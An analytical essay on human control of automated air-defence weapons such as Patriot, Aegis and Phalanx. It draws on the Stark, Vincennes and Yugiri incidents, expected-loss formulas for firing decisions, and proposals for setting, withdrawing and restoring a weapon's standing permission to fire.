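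Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* sets out two recommendations from the Army Research Laboratory team that examined the incidents: that the Army rethink the automation so that operators keep effective control, and that it re-examine how much expertise a Patriot crew needs. The Army added oversight to its engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into training, where soldiers now learn to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that training had not become substantially longer and that soldiers still left these jobs before they were truly proficient. The same kinds of error recurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no counts, and he has a position to defend because he warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, but he writes as an insider with more than 35 years on the system.

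### Army and Navy practice

The Army could have used Patriot differently. Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare the Army's approach with the Navy's use of Aegis, which can do much the same things.

| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Official preference | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine favours decisions by the crew |
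| Who identifies a track | The software, in automatic identification mode | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | "Rote drills", according to the Army's own board of inquiry | Manuals warn that equipment may be faulty |
| Structure of the automation | Broad modes | Separate rules for querying, identifying, dropping false tracks and firing |

The last row may matter as much as the attitudes. An Aegis crew can, for example, switch on automatic identification queries without switching on automatic fire. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence an engagement.

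Kahn and colleagues also report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. If so, requiring a human to approve each shot did not prevent those mistaken attacks.

The comparison rests on a handful of accidents in two services with different jobs. Crews on ships and at land batteries see different pictures of the airspace, and CSET gives no error rate per engagement for either system. The Navy's training did not remove the problem either. A 1991 manual that CSET quotes tells crews to have other aircraft look at an unidentified contact, but to assume it is an enemy if time is short and no identification reply comes. The Patriot crew reasoned the same way about the Tornado. CSET also accepts that the Navy's approach can fail, since the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misread a correct Aegis display.

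### A five-second minimum

ARI proposes that the U.S. Congress require by law at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if Congress was notified, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI aims to make human approval the default and to have those who want to remove it justify doing so.

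The table shows the effect of a five-second delay at the two missile speeds used earlier. The second row assumes a ship's interceptor that averages 700 m/s and launches five seconds late. An interceptor launched when the missile is L km away meets it at L × 700 / (700 + v) km from the ship, where v is the missile's speed in m/s.

| Effect of a five-second delay | At 300 m/s | At 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
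| Distance the missile covers | 1.5 km | 4.25 km |
| Interception happens closer to the ship by | 1.05 km | 1.9 km |
| Missile's distance afterwards, if the delay starts at Phalanx lock-on (8 km) | 6.5 km | 3.75 km |
| Missile's distance afterwards, if it starts when Phalanx would open fire (3.2 km) | 1.7 km | It has already hit the ship |

The effect of a five-second delay depends on when it begins. If it begins at lock-on, Phalanx loses no firing time, even against the faster missile, because the gun would not have opened fire before the delay ended. If it begins only when the gun is ready to fire, the faster missile arrives more than a second before the delay ends.

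The exemption avoids that outcome, but it means the law would barely apply to the weapons discussed here. The law presumably wouldn't cover close-in guns, vehicle protection systems or ship defences against fast missiles. Whether it covers Patriot depends on how the exemption applies. If the exemption covers whole systems, Patriot's role against ballistic missiles could exempt it even when it engages aircraft. If the exemption applies to each engagement separately, the law would cover a shot at a distant aircraft, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had about 12 times the legal minimum time.

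The rule might constrain drone defence. In the earlier example, an operator has 80 seconds between detecting a group of drones and the gun firing. If the five-second periods run one after another, 16 drones use up all 80 seconds. Running the periods at the same time, if the law allows it, would delay the gun very little but give the operator no extra time to examine each drone.

ARI's own reasoning also casts doubt on the five-second minimum. It argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator cannot process and override a recommendation, so manual and automatic modes are practically the same. By that argument, five seconds would be too short to help. ARI describes five seconds as a conservative minimum and a precondition for judgement, and says that operators also need training and displays that explain the machine's recommendation. A minimum could still stop a designer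 from giving a supervisor only one or two seconds for convenience when the weapon could wait longer before engaging its targets.

### Better displays, training and staffing

Some human-factors specialists reply that supervision fails because designers and commanders have done it badly. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) argue that no amount of training can make up for confusing displays. They favour "management by consent", in which the machine proposes an action and waits for approval, over "management by exception", in which it acts unless a person objects. They say the display should show the steps behind a recommendation, make the operator criticise that recommendation, and warn the operator when the automation is compensating for a fault, before the automation suddenly fails.

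The 2003 cases give this reply some support. A screen that listed the missing identification codes beside the missile symbol would have given the crew that fired on the Tornado a reason to wait. A plain warning that a ready launcher would fire at once might have stopped the tactical director. But Cowen and Williams, who work for a contractor in this field, describe planned experiments and report no results. They also make an exception for when almost no time is left.

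A better display can shorten the time spent noticing (N) and deciding (D), within limits. The Phalanx operator in the earlier illustration could stop the gun in time at 850 m/s only if a new display cut the total for these two steps from nine seconds to under five, with no loss of accuracy.

The case for training is stronger when operators have more time to act. Drzymala and colleagues asked their soldiers which single skill would most improve supervision. Of the 31 answers, eight were knowledge of the system and seven were critical or adaptive thinking. Hawley wants training built on hard cases, so that crews learn from experience when to trust the system. He warns that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations in which an operator must step in are also the hardest to reproduce.

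Staffing matters for the same reason. Hawley points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where organisations sustain very reliable performance in unpredictable conditions by staying constantly wary of small errors. Several had to build a separate culture at odds with their parent service. He judged that the Army's Patriot units had not managed this by 2017. But he also writes that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass ballistic missile attack, and he accepts that the system must then run with very little human involvement.

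## The trade-off between speed and human control

A crew defending itself can make the error of not firing at an attacker or of firing at something that is not attacking. Firing early on weak evidence makes the first error less common and the second more common, and waiting for better evidence does the reverse. U.S. warships in the Persian Gulf made each error once within 14 months during the Iran-Iraq War.

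### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

An Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 of the crew, and *Stark* never fired a weapon. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal inquiry, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released a censored copy of his report. The U.S. Naval Institute considers the report more authoritative than a parallel congressional study, whose staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

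The crew had more than an hour's notice. At 20:00 an American radar aircraft warned them, through another ship, that the Mirage was approaching. About 15 minutes later the captain told the tactical action officer, who was running the ship's defence, to watch the Mirage closely. Naval staff had briefed the captain that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. But the tactical action officer assumed the fighter would fly past.

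*Stark*'s own radar picked up the fighter at 21:01. Two minutes later, when the fighter was 80 km away, a radar operator asked permission to radio a standard warning. "No, wait," the officer answered. At 21:05 the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody in the operations room noticed. The fighter launched its first missile at about 21:07. Around then the officer saw the turn on radar, ordered the warnings and told an ensign to call the captain, who did not answer the call to his cabin. The first missile struck at about 21:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

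The crew therefore had about eight minutes after their own radar contact, and four after the turn. The Phalanx gun stayed on stand-by throughout, and its operator had left for the toilet at 20:50. The automatic aircraft-tracking equipment was broken. A sailor armed the launchers for chaff, a cloud of reflective material that decoys missiles, only seconds before the first hit. The ensign who took over the weapons console had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair.

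Sharp concluded that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the Stark without absorbing the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Switching the gun to automatic might not have been enough, because it had intermittently failed a self-test, the crew had not fired it since March, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire.

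The Iraqi pilot apparently made the opposite error. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that he believed his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq treated every ship as hostile. *Stark* was 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone according to American tracking data, and 20 miles outside according to Sharp's report.

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

After the attack on *Stark*, the United States revised its rules of engagement to stress that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* was operating under those rules when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying about 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, lists the *Stark* attack among the influences on the captain's decision.

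The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both military and civilian traffic, while *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the operations room. Aegis detected the aircraft 87 km away. Seven minutes and five seconds later, Captain Rogers decided to fire. He had known of a possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds, and had spent most of that time dealing with the boats.

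The crew misidentified the aircraft early. An operator had selected its track as it left the airfield, but his device for reading identification signals did not follow it. For almost 90 seconds, the device kept reading signals from near the runway, and it showed one military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, in weather that carried radio signals unusually far. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen.

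| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A civilian code throughout | A military code |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, 13,500 feet when hit | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | 445 knots |

One officer questioned the label, calling out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, crew members thought it was a civilian flight, and their captain judged it no threat to his ship.

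Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles (37 km) unless the aircraft turned away. He held back at that distance because his crew had detected no fighter radar, and waited roughly another minute and a half, until the aircraft was about 10 nautical miles away. Meanwhile, a sailor began reporting, more and more loudly, that the aircraft was descending. The large screen could not show altitude. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the correct altitude on a small display but passed on the sailor's report without checking it. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort data to fit what they expect.

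The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, head of U.S. Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive. Both men, like Fogarty, found the captain's decision reasonable, and all three belonged to the armed forces whose conduct was in question.

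On *Vincennes*, the automated parts of the Aegis system worked correctly, but the crew misidentified the aircraft, misreported its altitude and decided to fire. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. An automatic mode might not have spared the airliner either, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and a simple rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching would also have shot down Flight 655. A better display might have helped more, and Fogarty and Crowe recommended looking at ways to show altitude on the large screen.

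### How sure a crew must be

The rule given earlier for Patriot, that a crew minimising expected deaths should fire when p > F / (F + M), assumes that the interceptor always works. Suppose instead that the crew's weapon stops a real attacker with probability k. As before, p is the probability that the object is an attacker, F the deaths from a wrong shot and M the deaths from an unopposed attack. If a wrong shot always kills, the expected deaths are

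if the crew fires: (1 − p) × F + p × (1 − k) × M

if the crew holds fire: p × M

Firing is the better choice when

p > F / (F + k × M)

A less reliable weapon raises the threshold for firing, because the crew takes the same risk of killing the wrong people for a smaller chance of saving its own people.

The table applies the rule to the two ships with an assumed k of 0.9. It uses 37 deaths, the toll on *Stark*, for a typical missile attack and 400 for the loss of a cruiser with everyone aboard.

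| Situation | F | M | Fire if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark*: a single-seat fighter | 1 | 37 | 3% |
| *Vincennes*: a fighter that may only be passing | 2 | 400 | 0.6% |
| *Vincennes*: possibly an airliner | 290 | 400 | 45% |
| *Vincennes*: possibly an airliner, with losses like *Stark*'s | 290 | 37 | 90% |

The F-14 label therefore raised the crew's estimate of p and, by ruling out an airliner, also lowered the p they needed to justify firing from 45% or more to under 1%. Crowe argued that the label made little difference, because the captain would have had to treat an unidentified, possibly hostile aircraft the same way. Under the rule used here, however, he should have treated an unidentified aircraft differently, because it might have been carrying hundreds of passengers.

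The crew also needed a starting point for estimating p. In the month before the shootdown, U.S. ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February, so on an ordinary day even a challenged Iranian military aircraft was very unlikely to attack. A much higher p was justified on 3 July because Iranian fighters had taken off during an earlier battle in April, intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and the gunboats were already fighting. Nobody can say whether these facts justified an estimate of 45%.

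Counting lives also leaves out political consequences. By the table, *Stark* should have fired at a lone fighter if there was a 3% chance it was attacking. But two other Iraqi jets had flown similar attack routes that morning without attacking an American ship. If the U.S. Navy had fired at all such jets, the United States would soon have been at war with Iraq.

*Stark*'s crew also had less drastic options than firing. Ships in the fleet were under orders to take "graduated action", starting with a radio call. A mistaken warning usually does little harm, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack justified sending one, and the same was true of calling the gun's operator back. But in June 1988 a British Airways flight turned as the USS *Halyburton* had directed and nearly hit another airliner.

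### What a delay is worth

Waiting gives a crew time to recognise a harmless aircraft but leaves less time to stop a real attacker. Let s be the chance that the crew identifies a harmless aircraft as harmless during the wait. Over the same period the chance of stopping an attacker falls from k₀ to k₁. If the crew fires at anything it has not cleared, and never clears a real attacker by mistake, waiting is better than firing at once when

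(1 − p) × s × F > p × (k₀ − k₁) × M

The left side is the expected number of lives that identification saves, and the right side is the number that late firing loses.

If an aircraft that could be a fighter or an airliner is 60 km from a cruiser and flying at 200 m/s, the crew can wait a minute before deciding whether to fire. The aircraft covers at most 12 km in that time, which hardly reduces the ship's chance of shooting it down. But in the earlier example of a missile skimming the sea at 850 m/s, a ship that launches within about six seconds may have time for a second attempt, while one that waits 13 seconds longer gets only one. If each interceptor succeeds 70% of the time, a second attempt raises the probability of stopping the missile from 70% to 91% (1 − 0.3²).

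| | Aircraft at 60 km | Missile at the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attacker (p) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Deaths from a wrong shot (F) | 290 | 2 |
| Deaths from a successful attack (M) | 400 | 37 |
| Chance of clearing a harmless object (s) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chance of stopping an attacker, now → after waiting | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.91 → 0.70 |
| **Expected deaths if the crew fires now** | 165 | 3.3 |
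| **Expected deaths if it waits, then fires unless cleared** | 88 | 10.6 |
| **Expected deaths if it never fires** | 200 | 35 |

Waiting nearly halves the expected deaths in the cruiser case and triples them in the missile case. The inputs are illustrative, but the cruiser result would hold even if they changed substantially. The cruiser's chance of stopping an attacker could fall to 47% before waiting led to more expected deaths than firing at once. Waiting would also remain the better choice with a 10% chance of mistakenly clearing a real attacker. In the missile case, waiting would be only slightly worse than firing at once if a wrong shot killed 290 people, but no airliner flies at the missile's speed a few metres above the sea.

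Waiting does not help if s is zero. Rogers waited while the aircraft was still far enough away to allow it, but he received wrong information that made the aircraft look more dangerous. The time that Aegis provides is useful only if the crew can use it to identify an aircraft correctly.

### Whether an opponent's speed forces people out

A common argument for removing human decisions is that competition leaves no choice. It can be set out in four steps:

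1. An opponent that lets machines decide can complete an attack faster than people can respond.
2. A defender that waits for a human decision will therefore lose engagements that an automated defender would win.
3. Those losses cost more than the wrong shots that human decisions prevent.
4. Each side therefore removes people from its engagements, which gives the other side a reason to become faster still.

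The argument applies well to the sea-skimming missile. If the crew deliberates for a few seconds, the ship loses its second attempt to stop the missile, and a friendly aircraft is unlikely to behave the same way.

The idea of a trade-off between speed and human control fits some cases less well than others, partly because it conflates the speed of a weapon with the speed of the decision to use it. A drone flying at 50 m/s needs 100 seconds to cover 5 km whether a person or a program launched it. Faster software does not shorten that flight, though it may let the attacker coordinate more drones or change targets sooner.

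Defending a ship against a missile also usually leaves less time for human judgement than attacking does. The defender must act before the missile arrives, and the missile's course towards the ship is evidence of what it is. An attacker can usually choose when to strike and wait for a person to check the target. Some targets, such as a mobile launcher about to drive away, allow only minutes, but that is enough for some human judgement. A navy that needs an automatic gun against missiles does not necessarily need automatic target selection for its own strikes.

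A defender can also gain time by raising the radar. A radar 3,000 m up can in principle detect a missile flying 5 m above the sea from about 235 km away, by the horizon formula given earlier, compared with 27 km for a radar on the ship. For the 850 m/s missile, that increases the warning from 32 seconds to more than four and a half minutes. The ship still needs a way to guide interceptors beyond its own horizon, and keeping a radar aircraft overhead all day is expensive.

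Layers of defence make waiting less risky. Suppose a ship has an outer and an inner weapon, each with an independent 70% chance of stopping a missile. Holding back the outer weapon to identify a target lowers the total chance from 91% to 70%, whereas holding back a ship's only weapon lowers it from 70% to zero. An automatic short-range gun can therefore give people more freedom to delay firing at longer range.

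Geography limits how much time a force can gain. Crowe noted that operating near an airfield on land severely reduces the benefit of Aegis's long-range radar. Fogarty added that naval weapons could reach targets at longer range than sensors could evaluate them, and could often react faster than the sensors could. The competitive argument for speed is therefore somewhat stronger when a force has to operate close to a hostile coast.

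The claim that missed attackers do more harm than wrong shots also needs testing in each case, because wrong shots reduce a force's own fighting power. For example, automation meant to make Patriot faster contributed to the mistaken shootdowns of 2003, and the restrictions the U.S. Air Force then imposed left the system slower than before.

### Errors at machine speed

An automated weapon can also repeat a wrong shot before anyone stops it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre of CNAS defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do after it begins to fail and before a person can correct it. That harm depends on the task, the surroundings and the kind of human control. A weapon that stops for approval after each task gives its operator a chance to halt a failure before the next shot. In the extreme case, nobody can intervene and the weapon attacks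 the wrong targets until its magazine is empty, which would take about 20 seconds of firing for Phalanx.

Scharre's larger worry is that many weapons share the same software. Human crews make mistakes at different times and for different reasons, but a software fault can appear in every copy that meets the same conditions. Suppose 50 batteries each fight one engagement during a raid, and human crews err independently in 1 of every 100 engagements, while the software errs in only 1 of every 1,000. When the software does err, it errs in all 50 batteries at once.

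| | Human crews | Shared software |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong shots per raid | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance of five or more in one raid | About 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong shots in the worst plausible raid | A handful | 50 |

The software is ten times better on average but about seven times more likely to cause a disaster. Real systems fall between fully shared and fully independent errors. Batteries see different targets, which limits how far a software fault spreads, and crews with the same training can make the same mistake, as the Patriot crews did. A force can reduce the danger by varying its software or staggering updates, though either adds maintenance work.

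Scharre compares autonomous weapons with weapons that need human approval, and he treats the human as a natural fail-safe. The comparison is most convincing when the person has time and independent information. An operator with five seconds and a false symbol may approve all of the 50 wrong shots. Scharre's argument is also conceptual. He wrote that autonomous weapons generally did not yet exist, so he could not measure how often they failed. He also accepts that people make mistakes and commit atrocities.

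He lists unintended escalation in a crisis among the possible results of failure, alongside civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces. Two automated defences could cause such escalation even if both worked as designed. For example, one side's ships might lock a targeting radar onto any aircraft within 20 km, while the other side's aircraft fire at any ship that locks on. If an aircraft strays to 19 km, the ship locks on, the aircraft fires and the ship fires back. If each response takes two seconds, the two sides are exchanging fire within about six seconds, though neither government has decided to fight. Testing each system separately might not reveal the problem, because it arises from the two sets of rules together.

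Slower decisions after the first shot can contain such an incident. The crew of the *Stark* did not retaliate, and American officers went to Baghdad to investigate jointly with Iraq. The crew would have had to decide within a couple of minutes to defend the ship against the missiles, but a decision about retaliation could wait. A force can therefore automate defence against incoming weapons while leaving any counterattack to people. This separation matters even more when the warning is of a nuclear attack.

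### Drone swarms and the "risk of inaction"

Drone swarms make human control harder in a different way from fast missiles, because a crew that stops to examine one drone may have less time to deal with all the others.

Suppose an operator is 90% sure that a track is a hostile drone, but it could be a helicopter with four people aboard. A hostile drone would kill five people if it got through. A ten-second check has an 80% chance of recognising the helicopter, but it lowers the chance of stopping a drone by two percentage points. The check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 4 = 0.32 expected lives and loses 0.9 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.09, so it is worth making. If ten such tracks arrive together and the gun has to hold fire on all of them while the operator checks one, the expected loss rises to 0.9 lives, which is more than the check saves.

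The crew could avoid most of that harm if the weapon let them hold fire on only the doubtful track while the gun engaged the rest. The calculation also changes if the doubtful object is known to be unmanned, because destroying a friendly drone by mistake would mean losing equipment and perhaps information, but would not directly kill anyone.

Senior officials are pushing for faster decisions. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called small unmanned systems "the defining threat of our time" and wrote that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". He instructed military and Pentagon officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and to report each case to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates counter-drone work across the Pentagon (Vincent, 2026,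 *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo came amid a surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms.

The memo addresses the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. As Vincent describes it, the memo does not specify how long an operator should examine a track before firing, so its effect on control is indirect. Faster approval may leave less time to test a system near civilian air traffic, and operators may then have to catch errors that testing would have found.

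Officials may refuse requests too readily, because a wrongful shootdown leads to an inquiry, while a base that waits months for a jammer may suffer no visible harm until a drone attacks it. Recording delays and refusals would help to correct that. But under the instruction, as reported, only delays and refusals are recorded as risks. An approval that later contributes to the loss of a friendly helicopter does not appear in the same record, which gives officials a reason to approve doubtful requests.

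A fuller record would list both approvals and refusals, with the reason for each and what happened afterwards. After a year or two, commanders could estimate how often a delay had prevented a wrong shot and how often it had let a drone through. They need both estimates to judge whether waiting is worthwhile.

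## Permission set in advance, and how it is withdrawn and returned

A crew with no time to judge each shot can still decide beforehand which shots the weapon may take. The crew chooses an operating mode, follows standing orders about when to fire, and enters the criteria an object must meet before the software treats it as a target. Together, the mode, orders and criteria define the system's standing permission.

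### Modes, orders and criteria

Much depends on whether a Patriot crew selects automatic or semi-automatic mode. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, where objects are much easier to confuse. The Army's guidance ruled out the automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot, but crews used the mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for semi-automatic engagement. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was hit, and he thinks the experience made the Army complacent. The Army came to rely on a mode suited to ballistic missiles in airspace that also contained many other kinds of objects.

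Commanders also set a weapons control status for the air defence units in an area. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, including unidentified aircraft. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order.

Even a "weapons hold" order would probably not have saved the Tornado in 2003, because such an order depends on correct identification. It still allows fire in self-defence, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence at what the software had labelled a missile.

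Aegis crews can set finer limits through rules that the Navy calls doctrine. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, covers ship systems in general and describes how crews enter doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a U.S. Army War College monograph, states that the machine's authority to engage varies with the parameters and conditions that Aegis operators set. *AEGIS and Forge* (2021), a briefing from NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys ships and their weapons, lists a planning tool for optimising doctrine among the features of a newer version of Aegis.

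The Navy does not publish the rules themselves, but a simplified one might permit automatic fire at any object that

- is closing on the ship and within 20 km of it
- flies below 50 m and faster than 250 m/s
- returns no friendly identification signal.

Iran Air Flight 655, climbing through 13,500 feet at about 195 m/s, would have failed the height and speed tests. A slow drone would fail them too, and a missile diving from high altitude would fail the height test. The crew would have to deal with the drone and the missile by hand or write another rule for them.

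### Limits on target, area and time

Deveraux proposes a checklist for planners who intend to use autonomous weapons. They would set flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time a weapon may operate without human contact. They would also narrow the permitted targets for each phase of the operation and state the tactical reason for using the weapon. For a swarm of small drones defending a ground unit, he would mark one zone where the drones may fly and another where they may search and attack.

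Limits like these work by reducing the number of harmless objects that the software has a chance to misjudge:

expected wrong shots = harmless objects per hour × hours × share misidentified

Suppose six harmless aircraft an hour cross a battery's engagement area and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for a threat. A battery in automatic mode all day would fire an average of 0.144 wrong shots a day, or about one a week. If the commander allows automatic fire only during the two hours when an attack is most likely, the rate falls to about one every 12 weeks. Shrinking the area until half as many aircraft cross it halves the rate. However, if an attacker arrives outside those hours, a person must approve each shot.

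The CNAS principles, written by former U.S. deputy defence secretary Robert Work, give two examples of how much these limits matter. CAPTOR, a Cold War naval mine, released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine and ignored surface ships. In Work's view, its risk was extremely low because there were no civilian objects at the depth of its targets and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The other weapon, LOCAAS, could search 62 square miles of land for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders worried that the risk of a wrong attack grew with the area and duration of the search.

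### Whether choosing the limits is enough

Work argues that people have exercised appropriate judgement as long as the engagement follows from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. In his view, the weapon may then complete the attack alone, and supervision is optional. His example is a dispenser that releases 40 guided submunitions seconds before they strike. Supervising them all would take 40 operators, and nobody has demanded such supervision even for unguided weapons.

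Deveraux reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He concedes that automation bias and speed can make supervision of missile defences less meaningful than its supporters claim, and infers that the most important human decisions come earlier, when people set the parameters, position the weapon and decide to activate it. The Patriot shootdowns support his point about supervision, but the weakness of override doesn't show that the earlier decisions are any better.

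Hepworth and colleagues base their "meaningful human command" proposal on mission command, a military practice with four functions: establishing intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. A commander can complete the first three before an engagement, but monitoring has to continue afterwards, so by this account setting limits in advance is not enough. Hepworth and colleagues also judge that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

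Critics object that a person who sets limits doesn't know what will happen within them, which is why Boulanin and colleagues treat such limits as only one part of human control. American air defences have long operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody has clearly defined. Hawley, another critic, has seen officials treat it as satisfied when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console.

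Burak Oktenli, who researches the control of autonomous systems, objects that written limits do not enforce themselves. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the U.S. Military Academy, he argues that if a machine finishes an action before anyone can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. He wants a mechanism outside the AI, preferably anchored in hardware, to check each action against the commander's permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal version, in which software checks an AI system's acts, as they occur, against machine-readable legal instruments.

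The defenders of advance permission have the better case when the target is a sea-skimming missile, because almost nothing harmless meets the criteria and there is no time for any other form of control. Their case weakens as more harmless objects can meet the criteria. Under Work's own principles, advance permission is also sufficient only if whoever authorises or operates the weapon knows enough about its expected performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present.

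### The *Yugiri*, 4 June 1996

In June 1996, during the RIMPAC naval exercise in the Pacific, the crew of the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6E Intruder that was towing a target for them. According to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the drill tested how quickly the crew could respond to an air threat. They were supposed to identify the jet, then find the target behind it and engage that with live ammunition. Instead, the ship's Phalanx gun locked on to the jet and fired at 3,000 rounds a minute. Both airmen ejected, and *Yugiri* picked them up.

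A Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). In October, the newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the Japanese inquiry had found that the gunnery officer ordered the crew to fire before anyone had contacted the jet to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to notice the mistake.

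People had limited the gun in advance to one agreed target, in mid-ocean, during a planned drill. But the jet had to fly through the same airspace just ahead of the target, so safety depended on when the gun received permission to fire.

How much time the officer had depends on the length of the tow cable, and accounts of that length conflict. The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996) reports that a Japanese defence official put it at 100 yards, and adds that aircraft tow such targets as much as three miles behind them. TWZ gives about 2.5 miles. The Aviation Safety Network's user-edited *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* gives 5.5 to 6 km, and a speed of 340 knots. At that speed, a target on a 2.5-mile cable follows 23 seconds behind the jet, which is enough time to let the jet pass before switching on the gun. On a 100-yard cable it follows half a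 second behind, and no officer could have timed the order safely. The inquiry's emphasis on a premature order fits the longer cable better.

A defender of prior limits could fairly reply that the officer had control but used his judgement badly, and the inquiry could name the people responsible. But the officer had to remember to confirm the jet's position, and the gun could fire whether or not he did. If the gun had stayed locked until a second person confirmed that the jet was clear, the same limit would probably have prevented the shot. In combat, waiting for that confirmation would take seconds that a crew may not have.

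### Withdrawing permission

Every standing permission assumes that certain evidence will be available. Oktenli builds on this point in a second 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, arguing that when the evidence for an action fails, the system should lose permission for that action but keep its other permissions. His principle might apply to air defence as follows.

| What fails | What the system should stop doing | What it can still do |
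|---|---|---|
| Data link showing friendly aircraft | Firing automatically at objects that could be friendly aircraft | Track them; fire at objects with a missile's speed and height |
| Identification equipment | Treating silence as a sign of hostility | Ask the crew to identify the object by other means |
| Satellite navigation | Relying on it to enforce an area limit | Track with its own radar; fire with an operator's approval |
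| Radar, through jamming or damage | Firing automatically on radar data alone | Use cameras or another radar; warn the crew |

The battery that shot down the Tornado kept its permission to fire even though it lacked its link to headquarters and the codes for one identification mode. Under the rule in the second row, the jet's failure to reply would have been weaker evidence that it was hostile. The rule would not have been enough by itself to prevent the shootdown, because the software had also mistaken the jet's descent for a missile's.

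In his article on enforcement, Oktenli adds that a system should pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time. That default suits a loitering munition, a drone that circles while it searches for targets, because it can usually wait or return. On a ship under attack, aborting may mean an incoming missile hits, so a defensive gun needs some permissions granted in advance.

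### How permission should return

Withdrawing permission is easier than deciding when to return it. Oktenli describes a loitering munition that loses its data link and satellite navigation and correctly stops short of attacking. It then receives a clean position update, or the link comes back intermittently. If the software restores full permission as soon as one reading improves, the weapon may attack on evidence that is still mostly bad. He therefore wants the software to reduce permission at once but restore it only after good evidence has lasted, an independent source has corroborated it, an operator has given fresh approval, or some combination of these.

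The engineering idea behind this is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching off and switching back on. A thermostat that starts the heating at 18°C and stops it at 20°C does not keep switching on and off when the temperature is around 19°C. A weapon with a single threshold can repeatedly lose and regain permission when conditions hover near that threshold, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping".

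Control theory gives some support for making a system wait before it switches modes. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) cites 1999 work by João Hespanha and Stephen Morse on systems that switch between modes. Such a system can become unstable if it switches too fast, even if every mode is stable. If the modes are stable by a common margin, the system stays stable as long as it spends enough time in each one on average. This result concerns stability, so a designer cannot use it to decide how many seconds of good data are enough to trust an aircraft's identity.

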